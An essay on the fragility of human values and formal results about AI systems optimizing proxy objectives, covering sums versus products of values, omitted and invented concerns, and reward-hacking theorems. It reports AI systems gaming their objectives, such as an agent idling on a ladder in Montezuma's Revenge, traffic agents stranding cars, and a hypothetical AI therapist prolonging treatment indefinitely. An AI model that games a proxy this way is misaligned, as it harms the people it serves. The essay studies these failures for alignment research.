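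Suppose a woman has 100 free evenings. Her favourite concert is worth 10 to her the first time, and each repeat is worth half as much as the time before. Going 100 times is worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which totals less than 20. If she instead goes on 100 different outings worth 8 each, the total is 800.

Suppose an AI system plans her evenings. It assigns the correct value to each kind of evening when it is new, but doesn't account for the effect of repetition. It values 100 concerts at 1,000 in total and books them all, and she gets about 2.5% of the value she could have had. Anyone who checked the system's values by having it rate new evenings one at a time would find nothing wrong.

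Another way to model her dislike of repetition is to make every concert worth 10 and add a separate concern for variety, worth 5 for each different evening in the series. The 100 concerts then total 1,005, and the 100 different evenings total 1,300. Boredom is now a term in a sum over concerns, though it is scored over the whole series rather than for each evening. A system that omitted this term would still book the concerts, but she would get 77% of the value of the 100 different evenings.

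Both models describe a woman who prefers variety and a system that wrongly ignores repetition. The result is a disappointment in one model and a disaster in the other. Real boredom is more complicated than either model, since people don't tire of breathing, and a dish that is dull on the third day in a row may be welcome again after six months.

### Sums and products

*Value is Fragile* claims that losing a single dimension of value can make the future "null". A plain sum of separate concerns does not support that claim, and the essay leaves the long defence of it to Yudkowsky's earlier posts.

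In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product, rather than a sum, of fairly independent factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. (Forethought is a research group that studies how to handle the transition to advanced AI.) A future of happy, free clones could then fall far short of the ideal because it would lack diversity. They compare this to a person whose life goes well except for chronic pain or severe depression. That person's wellbeing may be much closer to the median than to that of people for whom everything goes well.

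Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model has N factors, each drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5 however many there are, but the average product is 2^−N, or about 0.03 with five factors. In that case, a score of 0.034 is enough to put a future in the top quarter, while a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. They also give an example with six factors, 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, whose average is 0.78 but whose product is 0.021.

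The pessimistic result depends on the factors' assumed range and independence as well as on multiplying them. If the five factors fell evenly between 0.8 and 1, the average product would be 0.59. If they ranged evenly from 0 to 1 but were always equal to each other, it would be 0.17. The number of factors also matters, and nobody knows how to count them. Splitting happiness into joy and contentment, each drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1, would halve the average value of the future. In a sum, splitting happiness's weight between the two would leave the average unchanged.

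Preferences that multiply factors together can also be written as a sum if every factor is above zero. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and keeps outcomes in the same order, so these preferences satisfy Debreu's conditions. Separability fails if a factor can be zero. When that factor is zero, the product is zero and improving the other factors makes no difference, though it would matter if that factor were positive.

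Sums and products also lead to different choices under risk. Suppose a coin toss decides the future, and there are two coins to choose from. The first brings both happiness and freedom on heads and neither on tails. The second brings only happiness on heads and only freedom on tails. Someone who adds the two concerns with equal weights is indifferent between the coins. Someone who multiplies them prefers the first coin, because its average value is 0.5 and the second is always worth 0.

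Keeney had already studied preferences of this kind in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971), which derives formulas that include the sum as a special case. For two concerns, with scores u1 and u2 between 0 and 1, the formula is

U = k1·u1 + k2·u2 + k3·u1·u2

The three constants add up to 1. If k3 is 0, the formula is a sum, and if k3 is 1 and the others are 0, it is a product. Comparing the two coins gives k3, because the first has a value of 0.5 and the second has a value of 0.5 × (1 − k3).

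Moorhouse and MacAskill define value through gambles too. On their scale, a future is worth 0.03 if it is as good as a gamble with a 3% chance of one of the best achievable futures and a 97% chance of human extinction. People who call an endlessly replayed experience almost worthless should therefore accept near-certain extinction for a small chance of something better. Many who find the replay dismal might refuse that gamble, and their values would then be closer to a sum of separate concerns.

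### Wholes and their parts

Yudkowsky's other two minds resemble an example from G. E. Moore's *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore thought that a beautiful object has little or no value if nobody is conscious of it, and that being conscious of something neutral may have little value. But he thought that being conscious of a beautiful object is very valuable. Philosophers use the term "organic unity" for a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts.

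The mind that makes discoveries without experiencing them lacks the consciousness, and the one that only feels as if it has made a discovery lacks the object of that consciousness. If Moore was right, the loss of one part may remove nearly all the value in each case, and we can explain this without treating value as a product of all human concerns.

On Moore's account, unlike Dancy's holism, a part keeps the same value wherever it occurs, and the extra value belongs to the whole.

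In *The additive fallacy*, Shelly Kagan (1988) criticized a common kind of argument that overlooks such combinations. James Rachels had described two men who each want a young cousin dead. One drowns his cousin, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and watches. Rachels thought they behaved equally badly, and inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kagan objected that this inference works only if killing rather than letting die adds the same amount of wrongness in every case. It might add none in the case of the two murderous men but a lot in a case involving two doctors.

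The headstone test has the same weakness. If concerns are multiplied together, changing one has no effect while another is at zero. Someone who valued variety might see no point in adding it to a universe with no conscious beings, and an observer could wrongly conclude that this person did not value variety.

Wolfgang Schwarz defends additivity by treating it as a rule for organizing our thoughts about value. If we think we ultimately want only to be rich and famous, but find that the values of the two don't add up, we should revise our list of what we want. Happiness seems good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one, but Schwarz replies that what matters is whether people get what they deserve, which can be a separate item on the list. Likewise, the aunt may never have valued independence as such, only her brother's ability to carry out his own plans. *On the Nature, Existence and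 Significance of Organic Unities* also casts doubt on Moore's principle and examines his method of asking what a thing would be worth if it existed alone.

Schwarz's approach often reveals what somebody really cares about. But if we can always add another item, finding that human values are additive is no longer a discovery about them. Five concerns have 26 combinations of two or more, and adding a term for each combination would let a sum fit the aunt, the concertgoer and Moore. An AI system could then share all five original concerns but omit a combination that supplies most of the value.

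### Concerns that resist weighing

Some separable preferences cannot be written as a sum. Suppose a judge gives justice lexical priority over saving money, so that she considers cost only when two options are exactly equally just. No weight on justice is large enough to represent her preferences. With a weight of 1,000, an improvement of 0.0005 in justice adds only 0.5, so a saving worth 0.6 would outweigh it. Any larger weight fails in the same way for a smaller improvement. Her preferences violate Debreu's requirement that preferences have no sudden jumps.

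The judge cares about money, so she doesn't omit that concern. But two verdicts are hardly ever exactly equally just, so her choices would look almost the same if she did omit it.

Sacred values, which people refuse to trade for ordinary goods such as money, seem to have this kind of priority. In experiments that Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital money. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he chose to save the boy. Behaviour is often more flexible than these reactions suggest. Parents who say that no amount of money could compensate for a risk to their child still drive the child to birthday parties. Their refusal may reflect a very large weight or a rule against discussing the trade, rather than true lexical priority.

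The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that hard choices are a different kind of problem. Suppose a graduate thinks that a career in law is neither better nor worse than one in music. If the two were equally good, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer should make law the better choice, but the graduate still doesn't think it is. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang proposed that two such options can be "on a par", which is distinct from being better, worse or equally good. Others say that the graduate is merely uncertain which career is better, or that "better" is vague. If Chang is right, no single sum can represent the graduate's values, because one total is always higher than, lower than or equal to another.

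Giving a person a range of weights keeps part of the model. Suppose a niece thinks that any weight on safety from 0.5 to 0.7 is reasonable, with the rest on independence. At 0.5 the care home scores 0.60 and the flat 0.70, while at 0.7 the home scores 0.72 and the flat 0.62. Neither option is better at every weight she considers reasonable, and raising the flat's safety score by 0.01 would not change that. Her values are then a region in the value space instead of a point. Omission still makes sense, since a person omits a concern if zero is the only weight they consider reasonable for it. Reweighting becomes less definite, because two people's regions can overlap.

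Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only views on which every pair of prospects can be compared, and they call this "a very substantive assumption". We therefore can't use their multiplicative model to judge how fragile the future would be for somebody with Chang's view of value.

Another objection to relying on weights is that human values belong to different psychological types. A Muslim who avoids wine for religious reasons and someone who dislikes its taste may turn down the same glass with equal firmness. A better wine might tempt the second person, but it would not affect the first person's religious rule. Tastes, taboos and ambitions also change at different stages of life and respond differently to social pressure. A good enough model might include all these facts in its scoring rules, but two people's weights in today's choices would not be enough to predict their choices in a new situation.

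### When a sum is close enough

A sum can be useful even when it is only approximately right. Keeney offered his formulas partly as approximations for cases where the required assumptions fail. Suppose a person's true values are a product of five factors, each usually near 0.8. An ordinary outcome then has a value of about 0.8⁵, or 0.328. Near that point, raising one factor by 0.01 adds about 0.0041, so the best-fitting sum gives every factor a weight of 0.41 and subtracts a constant.

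If one factor rises to 0.85 and another falls to 0.75, the product is 0.326 and the sum gives 0.328, a difference too small for a questionnaire to detect. But if four factors rise to 1 and the fifth falls to 0, the factors still add up to 4, so the sum still gives 0.328, although the true value is now zero. An AI system that had learned this sum would rate a life with no freedom but everything else perfect the same as an ordinary life.

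A value function can therefore agree closely with the human one on nearly all outcomes and still favor a terrible one. A team at Dovetail Research proved a general version of this in *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*. Suppose researchers know that a system's value function is within some small tolerance of the human one, except on a small share of sampled outcomes. However small the tolerance and the share, some function meets this condition but gives its highest score to the outcome that humans consider worst. The proof constructs such a function by adding a narrow spike to the human one at that outcome. The team acknowledged that this function is unnatural and that the theorem does not show how likely training is to produce one like it.

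The error in the five-factor example comes from fitting a sensible formula to ordinary cases and does not require such a spike. It is largest when one concern is almost entirely unmet and the others are very well met. People rarely encounter such outcomes, so their everyday choices provide little evidence about whether their values in these cases are closer to a sum or a product.

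## Formal results on omitted and invented concerns

A system that optimizes strongly searches so many options that it can reach outcomes far outside everyday experience. Several researchers have worked out mathematically when this leads to disaster. They compare what designers want with a proxy objective, the goal the system actually pursues.

### A recommender that ignores well-being

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by L attributes, and people want more of each. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, and each has a minimum value. The designers give the system a proxy objective that includes fewer than L of these attributes, and the system keeps changing the world to raise its score on that proxy.

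Their example is a system that ranks online content. People care about four attributes: ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). The true value is A + B + C + D, and the limit is A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

If no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts from the first row of this table, it might pass through the other rows.

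| A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does some good at first because revenue starts so low that raising it uses few resources. Later, the system's score keeps rising while the true value falls below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that every pair of attributes the designers might have chosen eventually led to a loss.

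Their Theorem 1 states that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its floor. Suppose instead that the world settled while well-being, which the proxy omits, was still above its floor. The system could then lower well-being slightly and spend the freed resources on revenue. This would raise its score, because the proxy counts revenue but not well-being. The system would therefore keep changing the world, so that state could not be final.

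The proof assumes that cutting a neglected attribute always frees resources for the others. This is false when the neglected attribute helps to produce one that the proxy includes. If miserable users leave the site, for example, the system can increase revenue and engagement by preserving some well-being, but only up to the point where the same resources would increase them more if used elsewhere.

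### When the loss has no limit

Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum may or may not be a disaster. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, happiness and beauty. The true value is their sum, the limit is 2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. If neither can fall below zero, the system ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This is a loss if the world began with 3 units of each, but a slight gain if it began with 2 of each.

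Now suppose beauty can fall to −10, making the world hideous rather than plain. Cutting beauty from 0 to −10 frees only enough resources for another 0.07 units of happiness, but the system makes the cut anyway, and the total falls to −5.7. If beauty could fall to −1,000, the total would be about −996.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives general conditions for this kind of loss. Optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any level we care to name if both of these are true:

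- Moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad, so gains in some attributes cannot make up for ever larger losses in others.
- At least one neglected attribute can fall far enough.

The first condition fails if people value beauty twice as much as happiness and the limit is happiness + beauty ≤ 5. A system that counts only beauty would then replace each unit of happiness with a unit of beauty, which people value twice as much, so ignoring happiness would do no harm, however low its floor.

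Theorem 2 also shows how an omission can be disastrous when value is a plain sum. Omitting a concern seemed to remove only one term's worth of value, but that assumed the term would fall to zero, and it may fall far below zero. This does not explain well why losing boredom would ruin the future, because novelty seems to have a lower limit, which is complete repetition. Suffering has no such obvious limit, so a system that did not care about suffering might do far more damage than one that did not care about novelty.

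Neth objects that the first condition rules out any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no world is worth less than −100, for example, then lowering an attribute can't take the value below −100, even if the attribute falls by a million units.

Neth proposes a different condition: some neglected attribute is above its floor today, and every possible world in which it hits the floor is worse than the present one. If this holds, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. The condition can hold even if there is a limit to how bad things can get, but the guaranteed loss could be small. Neither result indicates how long the loss would take.

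### Changing the objective over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing any attribute that the proxy leaves out. Every gain in the proxy score would then be a real gain, but it is hard to make a system protect many attributes that nobody has described.

The other remedy is to update the proxy as the world changes. People calculate each attribute's sensitivity, which is how much a small increase in the attribute adds to the true value, divided by how much of the limit that increase uses. In the first row of the recommender table, the sensitivity is 1/4 for revenue, 1/8 for engagement, and 1/12 each for diversity and well-being. Revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivities, so they are the right attributes to include in the proxy at first. As diversity and well-being become scarce, their sensitivities rise, and people can add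 them to the proxy before the system does much harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that small steps of this kind improve the world as long as the system wastes nothing. Without that assumption, a system might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not stop them from changing its objective. People could in theory reach the best possible state by combining the two remedies.

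Neth points out that this requires the people in charge to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters in each situation, but they used a proxy in the first place because they could not do this. A simpler rule is to stop the system whenever things seem to be getting worse, but that works badly if the harm appears years later or could have another cause. People also cannot add a concern to the proxy if they have never noticed that they have it.

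### Staying at the means forever

The manager who came to value complete inspection files for their own sake had turned a means into an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how an AI system can acquire an invented concern in a similar way. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that wrongly assumes she likes them will keep cooking vegetables when it could be looking for healthier ice cream.

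To study how much damage this mistake can do, they describe a world with three states:

- The ordinary state gives a reward of 0. A system that tries to leave it succeeds at each step with a small probability ε.
- The means gives a reward of −1 per step. The system can stay there or move on to the goal.
- The goal gives a large reward M, after which the system returns to the ordinary state.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full trip takes 102 steps on average: 100 in the ordinary state, one at the means and one at the goal. It earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst possible plan is to go to the means and stay there, which averages −1 per step.

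Suppose the system's learned objective is correct except that it scores the means at 5 instead of −1. A full trip earns 105 points by this objective, or 1.03 per step, but staying at the means earns 5 per step. So the system stays there forever, which is the worst possible result. With these numbers, any score for the means above 0.99 has the same effect, and 0.99 is less than 1% of the score for the goal.

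Marklund and colleagues state the result more generally. Call a state's prospects the reward that the best plan would collect from that state onwards, beyond its long-run average. They define a confused objective as a mixture:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × prospects

The degree of confusion is β. In the numerical example, the means has prospects 97 points higher than the ordinary state because the goal is only one step away, so a β of just over 0.02 is enough to keep the system at the means. Any fixed β above zero, however small, provably leads to the worst result if M is large enough and ε small enough. But if M and ε are fixed, a small enough β is harmless, as any β below 0.02 would be in this example.

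Rewarding progress does not always cause this problem. Potential shaping, which STARC treats as an irrelevant change, also rewards a system for approaching a goal, but gives it no extra reward for standing still or going in circles. The confused objective rewards the system again for every step it spends at the means.

### How sensible choices mislead a system

Developers often teach a system what people want by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they prefer. The standard method assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards in it. Sensible people also consider what is likely to happen next, so they may prefer a clip that ends in a state that is a means to later reward over one that ends in an ordinary state.

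Marklund and colleagues analysed what the standard method learns from people who judge clips by both rewards and prospects. When each clip shows a single step and both clips in a pair start from the same state, the learned reward equals the prospects plus a constant, so the confusion is complete (β = 1). Collecting more comparisons does not help, because the same error affects every answer. With longer clips, the method learns some combination of rewards and prospects.

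They expect trouble when a goal is valuable but hard to revisit and a means to it is easy to repeat but unpleasant or useless in itself. They cite an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder to get a key. Completing the level ends the game, but the character can stand on the ladder for any length of time. A system trained on human preferences stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

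Their more worrying example is hypothetical. Therapists treat obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. An AI therapist that learned from professional transcripts might value these short successes for their own sake. Curing the patient would put an end to them, so the AI might keep asking the patient to resist for just one minute, indefinitely.

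The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state world. Marklund and colleagues also accept that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of true rewards and prospects. The ladder suggests that something similar can happen in a richer setting, but how often this happens is an empirical question.

### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much designers would have to specify to avoid every kind of dangerous error. The result covers objectives that designers fix in advance and that score outcomes, such as whether a disease is cured, rather than actions.

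They define catastrophe by comparing two robots. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. An extremely capable robot with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world to suit that goal. A result is catastrophic if it is worse than some threshold between these two outcomes.

Suppose each possible outcome is in one of 1,000 boxes, and the designers do not know which box the system will be able to open. The system will take whichever outcome in that box its objective ranks highest. To be reasonably safe, the designers need an objective that ranks a good outcome highest in most of the boxes. If learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, they need new information for every box.

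The theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the objective must contain about what the designers want:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the average chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taken for the outcome where that chance is highest. In the example, p is 1/1,000. D measures how far the safety threshold is above the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal. If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal produces about 0.001, D is about 4 bits, so a safe objective needs at least 4,000 bits. With the same D and a p of one in a billion, a safe objective would need about half a gigabyte.

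Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For an AI agent that maintains an electricity grid's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one outcome in a thousand is good, about ten bits can pick one out, however complicated it is. Their estimate therefore holds only if good outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

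The theorem also assumes that the designers fix the objective before the system learns about its environment, that the system finds the best plan for that objective, and that which outcomes are possible is unrelated to which are good. Its least realistic assumption is that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. The weighted sum is at the opposite extreme, because once we know the weights on three concerns and how to score them, we can evaluate every outcome.

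To allow for some generalization, Marklund and colleagues extended the theorem to groups of equally valuable outcomes. They argue that this would hardly reduce the information needed if each group's outcomes were either all possible or all impossible. But suppose each of a group's 1,000 outcomes has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being possible. A capable system could then reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and 1/p would fall from 1,000 to 1.6. A system that understood broad categories such as "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt" might therefore need much less information than the theorem suggests.

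### What limits on capability change

A less capable system can be safe with a worse objective. Marklund and colleagues proved that even a tiny amount of information about what people want can produce better results than a harmless baseline behaviour, if designers limit how hard the system optimizes. In their model, the limit is a penalty for moving away from that baseline. Developers do something similar when they keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself during training, or stop training early.

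This theorem shows that a useful limit exists, but not where it is or how much it would improve the results. A limit that is too tight wastes much of what the system could do, and one that is too loose may allow a catastrophe. Herrmann and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, similarly argue that whether to delegate decisions to an imperfectly aligned system depends on the accuracy of its beliefs and the range of actions open to it, as well as its values.

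Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the system keep learning what people want while it works. Their information theorem does not apply to such a system, because its objective is not fixed in advance.

### Comparing the two errors

We can adapt the recommender to compare omission and invention directly. One system omits well-being. Another gives all four attributes their correct weight of 1, but also values sending notifications for its own sake, with a weight of 1.01. Nobody wants the notifications, and they use up resources just as the other attributes do. For each of three limits, the table gives the highest possible true value and the true value each system ends with.

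| Limit on resources | Best possible | Omits well-being | Invents notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes add up to at most 20, floor of 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Their squares add up to at most 100, floor of 0 | 20 | 17.3 | 17.9 |
| Their powers of 2 add up to at most 80, floor of −100 | 17.3 | −85.8 | 16.0 |

Under the first limit, omission does no harm, because each unit taken from well-being becomes a unit of something people want equally, but invention destroys everything people want, because notifications always give the system a slightly better return. Under the third limit, each further unit of an attribute takes more resources than the last. A system whose objective includes notifications therefore soon stops adding them and spends most of its resources on things people want, whereas a system whose objective omits well-being keeps cutting it for smaller and smaller gains.

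Time in the three-state world plays the same role as resources under the first limit. The system's average score depends only on the share of time it spends in each state, so its millionth step at the means counts as much as its first. This assumption is fairly realistic, because developers train many AI systems on objectives that add up a score for each step. A designer could reduce the reward for repeating a means, but would have to know which means to reduce it for.

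The conditions for unlimited loss from omission are realistic for some concerns. Many things people want have diminishing returns, and pain can probably become far worse than it is in an ordinary life. But the theorem only covers objectives that leave a concern out completely. Grace's objection to Yudkowsky's examples applies here, since a system that learns from many human judgments may acquire at least a rough version of most concerns. A rough version may still not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system can also cause serious harm by trading off the right attributes at the wrong rates.

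Concerns seem easier to invent by accident than to omit. A system can confuse means with ends even when nobody has forgotten anything, because its training method can make incorrect inferences from sensible choices. Systems that learn from human preferences also pick up features that nobody values even as a means.

All these disasters also depend on people leaving the system running with the same objective. Anyone watching *Montezuma's Revenge* would soon notice a character stuck on a ladder, but clinic staff might take much longer to notice that their patients succeed at every session and never recover.

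## Is reweighting harmless under strong optimization?

The recommender omitted a concern or invented one, but it never gave people's own concerns the wrong relative weights. If people differ mainly in how they weight shared concerns, the danger of giving one person great power depends on how much harm wrong weights can do.

### Dividing one unit of resources

In the earlier example, a person has three concerns with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and three AI systems get them wrong. One swaps the largest and smallest weights, one drops the smallest concern, and one gives a weight of 0.2 to something the person does not value. Suppose each system has one unit of land to divide among its concerns. The numbers are only illustrative.

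The outcome depends on how much value a concern gets from its share r of the land:

- If value is linear, it equals r, so doubling a share doubles its value.
- If value is the square root of r, doubling a share adds only 41%.
- If value is the logarithm of r, each doubling adds the same amount, and value falls without limit as the share approaches zero.

If value is linear in land, a system gives all the land to the concern with the largest weight. If value is logarithmic, the best shares equal the weights. If value is the square root of land, the best shares are proportional to the squares of the weights, so the person's ideal shares are 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. These give a total value of 0.616. The system with swapped weights reverses the first and last shares, and the person gets 0.470, or 24% less.

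| Error | Loss, linear value | Loss, square-root value | Loss, logarithmic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 60% | 24% | 24% |
| Omission | 0% | 5% | no limit |
| Invention | 0% | 7% | 20% |

The linear and square-root columns give losses as percentages of the attainable value. A logarithm has no natural zero, so the last column gives the share of the land whose loss would leave the person equally badly off if a perfect system divided the rest. Measured in land, the square-root losses would be 42%, 11% and 14%.

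Reweighting is the worst error in two of the three columns. Swapping the weights does worse than ignoring them and dividing the land equally, which would lose 33%, 6% and 7% in the three columns. Omission is the worst error in the logarithmic column, where every concern must be at least partly met. If 0.1% of the land reached the omitted concern by accident, the loss there would be 59%. The logarithmic case is a version of the multiplicative model.

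The zeros in the linear column depend on specific assumptions. Omission causes no loss there only because the system dropped the smallest concern; dropping the largest would cause a 40% loss. Invention causes no loss only because the system's largest weight, 0.4, is still on something the person wants. If land produced the invented good 2.1 times as efficiently as everything else, that good would be worth 0.42 per unit to the system, which would use all the land for it and leave the person with nothing. A small invented reward for a means to an end had a similar effect in Marklund and colleagues' three-state world. In the table, a neglected concern is also assumed to get no land but never become actively worse, unlike the omitted concerns in the theorems on unlimited loss.

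### A limit on the cost of wrong weights

Swapping the largest and smallest weights is a big error. Smaller errors in the weights cause less loss, and if no concern's score can be negative, we can calculate an upper limit on the loss.

Suppose none of the system's ratios between weights is wrong by more than a factor of k. We can then rescale its weights so that each lies between the true weight and k times the true weight. The total it gives any outcome then lies between the true value and k times the true value. The outcome it chooses scores at least as high by its own weights as the one the person would have chosen, so the true value of its choice is at least 1/k of the best possible.

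If no ratio between weights is off by more than 10%, for example, the person gets at least 91% of the attainable value. With the swapped weights, the ratio of the first weight to the third is 0.4 instead of 2.5. That is off by a factor of 6.25, so the person is guaranteed only 16% of the attainable value.

This limit on reweighting holds however many options the system searches. Omitting or inventing a concern makes the ratio wrong by an infinite factor, so neither error has a guaranteed limit.

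The guarantee fails when scores can be negative. Suppose a person gives happiness and the avoidance of suffering equal weight, while a system gives happiness twice as much weight as avoiding suffering. The system can create a population with 100 units of happiness and 150 units of suffering, which adds 50 by its own weights but subtracts 50 by the person's. A million such populations would subtract 50 million by the person's weights, even though the system has the same concerns as the person and gets one ratio wrong by a factor of two.

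The guarantee also requires the person and the system to score each concern by the same rule. It would not cover a system that gave happiness the right weight but defined happiness slightly differently.

### When a higher score means a worse outcome

A system in training may never reach the best outcome by its own standard, so it also matters whether it improves things along the way. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true objective hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In that case, a change that raises the proxy score could lower the true one.

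Omitting or reweighting concerns can make a proxy hackable, but neither always does. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If all three rooms matter equally, a proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though the two rooms together are worth more. A proxy that weights the rooms equally is unhackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it wrongly prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom to cleaning the kitchen alone.

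However, almost no proxy is unhackable if the robot can also act at random. Consider two policies under the proxy that leaves out the kitchen. The first cleans only the attic, with a probability of 0.6. The second always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with a probability of 0.5. The proxy ranks the first higher, at 0.6 to 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system can choose any mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, apart from trivial cases in which one of the two objectives gives every policy the same value.

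By this definition, a tiny reweighting that reverses the ranking of one pair of policies is as hackable as a complete omission. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too strict, and that a hackable proxy need not cause harm in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a more lenient definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable if fully optimizing it leaves people worse off than some ordinary reference policy would. In the earlier example, an equal division of the land could serve as that reference policy.

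In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) compared wrong weights with other errors by training AI agents on nine flawed objectives in simulations of road traffic, a COVID epidemic, diabetes treatment and a video game. Four objectives covered the right concerns but weighted them wrongly, and the true score fell as the agents became more capable in one of the four. The other five replaced a concern, left one out, added one or measured one in only part of the area, and the true score fell in four of them.

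One of those objectives rewarded a high average speed on a motorway instead of short journeys. Small networks learned to let cars merge smoothly, but larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, which kept the other traffic moving fast and left the passengers stranded.

This is some evidence that wrong weights are usually a milder problem, but nine hand-picked cases cannot establish a general rule. One reweighting that seemed harmless also became harmful with longer training. In the video game, the objective penalized jerky movement too lightly, and the true score rose with the proxy at first, then fell.

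*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) explains why such reversals happen. An agent's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and the highest reward is always at a corner. A small error in the reward doesn't change which corner is best, but a larger one can. The linear column of the table works the same way, since nothing changes until one weight overtakes another. In experiments on small simulated worlds with randomly generated rewards, the true reward rose and then fell 19.3% of the time.

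### Agreement in ordinary cases

People may seem to share the same values partly because they rarely face extreme choices. In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, Alexander (2018) observed that utilitarians, religious believers and people who judge acts by moral rules all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. He suggested that if each group could rearrange the universe to suit its theory, utilitarians might fill it with rats on heroin, and religious believers with giant jewelled cubes in which people sing God's praises. He compared the theories to train lines that share a track across San Francisco, then split towards opposite ends of the region.

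Part of this divergence is statistical. Arm strength and grip strength are correlated, but the person with the strongest arm seldom has the strongest grip. This effect alone does not produce a disaster. Suppose we score a million possible futures by two moral views, and the scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.9. The future that ranks highest on the first view will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average on that view and, on average, about 4.4 on the second. Supporters of the second view would probably not get their top choice, but they would get a future they consider better than nearly all the others.

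Reweighting leads to disaster only if the correlation breaks down at the extremes. Alexander thought that this happens with morality, since a religious believer would not consider a universe of drugged rats second best. But the drugged rats come from a theory that values only pleasure and so omits nearly everything else most people value. The example shows how people who behave alike can turn out to have different lists of concerns once they reduce their morality to one principle and have the power to act on it. It does not show that reweighting is dangerous. Alexander reported that his own intuitions draw on all the moral theories at once, so he would dislike the extreme outcome of any one of them.

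### What spares humans?

Carlsmith states the problem more generally in *An even deeper atheism*. The argument for fragility holds that two sets of values can agree over a familiar range of outcomes but disagree when a powerful optimizer searches a much wider one. This argument isn't specific to machines, so if it counts against an AI system whose values are slightly wrong, it also seems to count against most people, since their values differ slightly from one another's.

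Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept an eternity of one perfect experience, or bliss in a simulated world, which Yudkowsky considered nearly worthless. By his standard, they omit a concern. Two egoists, Bob and Sally, each want a good life for themselves, so they have the same concerns but different inclusion weights. Two utilitarians might both want to maximize pleasure but disagree about which experience is best, and each would then fill the galaxies with something the other thinks is wasteful. A classical utilitarian might aim for a universe of bliss, while a negative utilitarian, who cares only about preventing suffering, might prefer an empty one.

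None of these people differ from one another only in the positive weights they give to the same things, with each thing scored in the same way and never below zero. The limit on the loss from wrong weights therefore doesn't protect any of them from the others. Carlsmith's examples are stronger evidence against the claim that human differences are reweightings than against the claim that reweightings are fairly safe.

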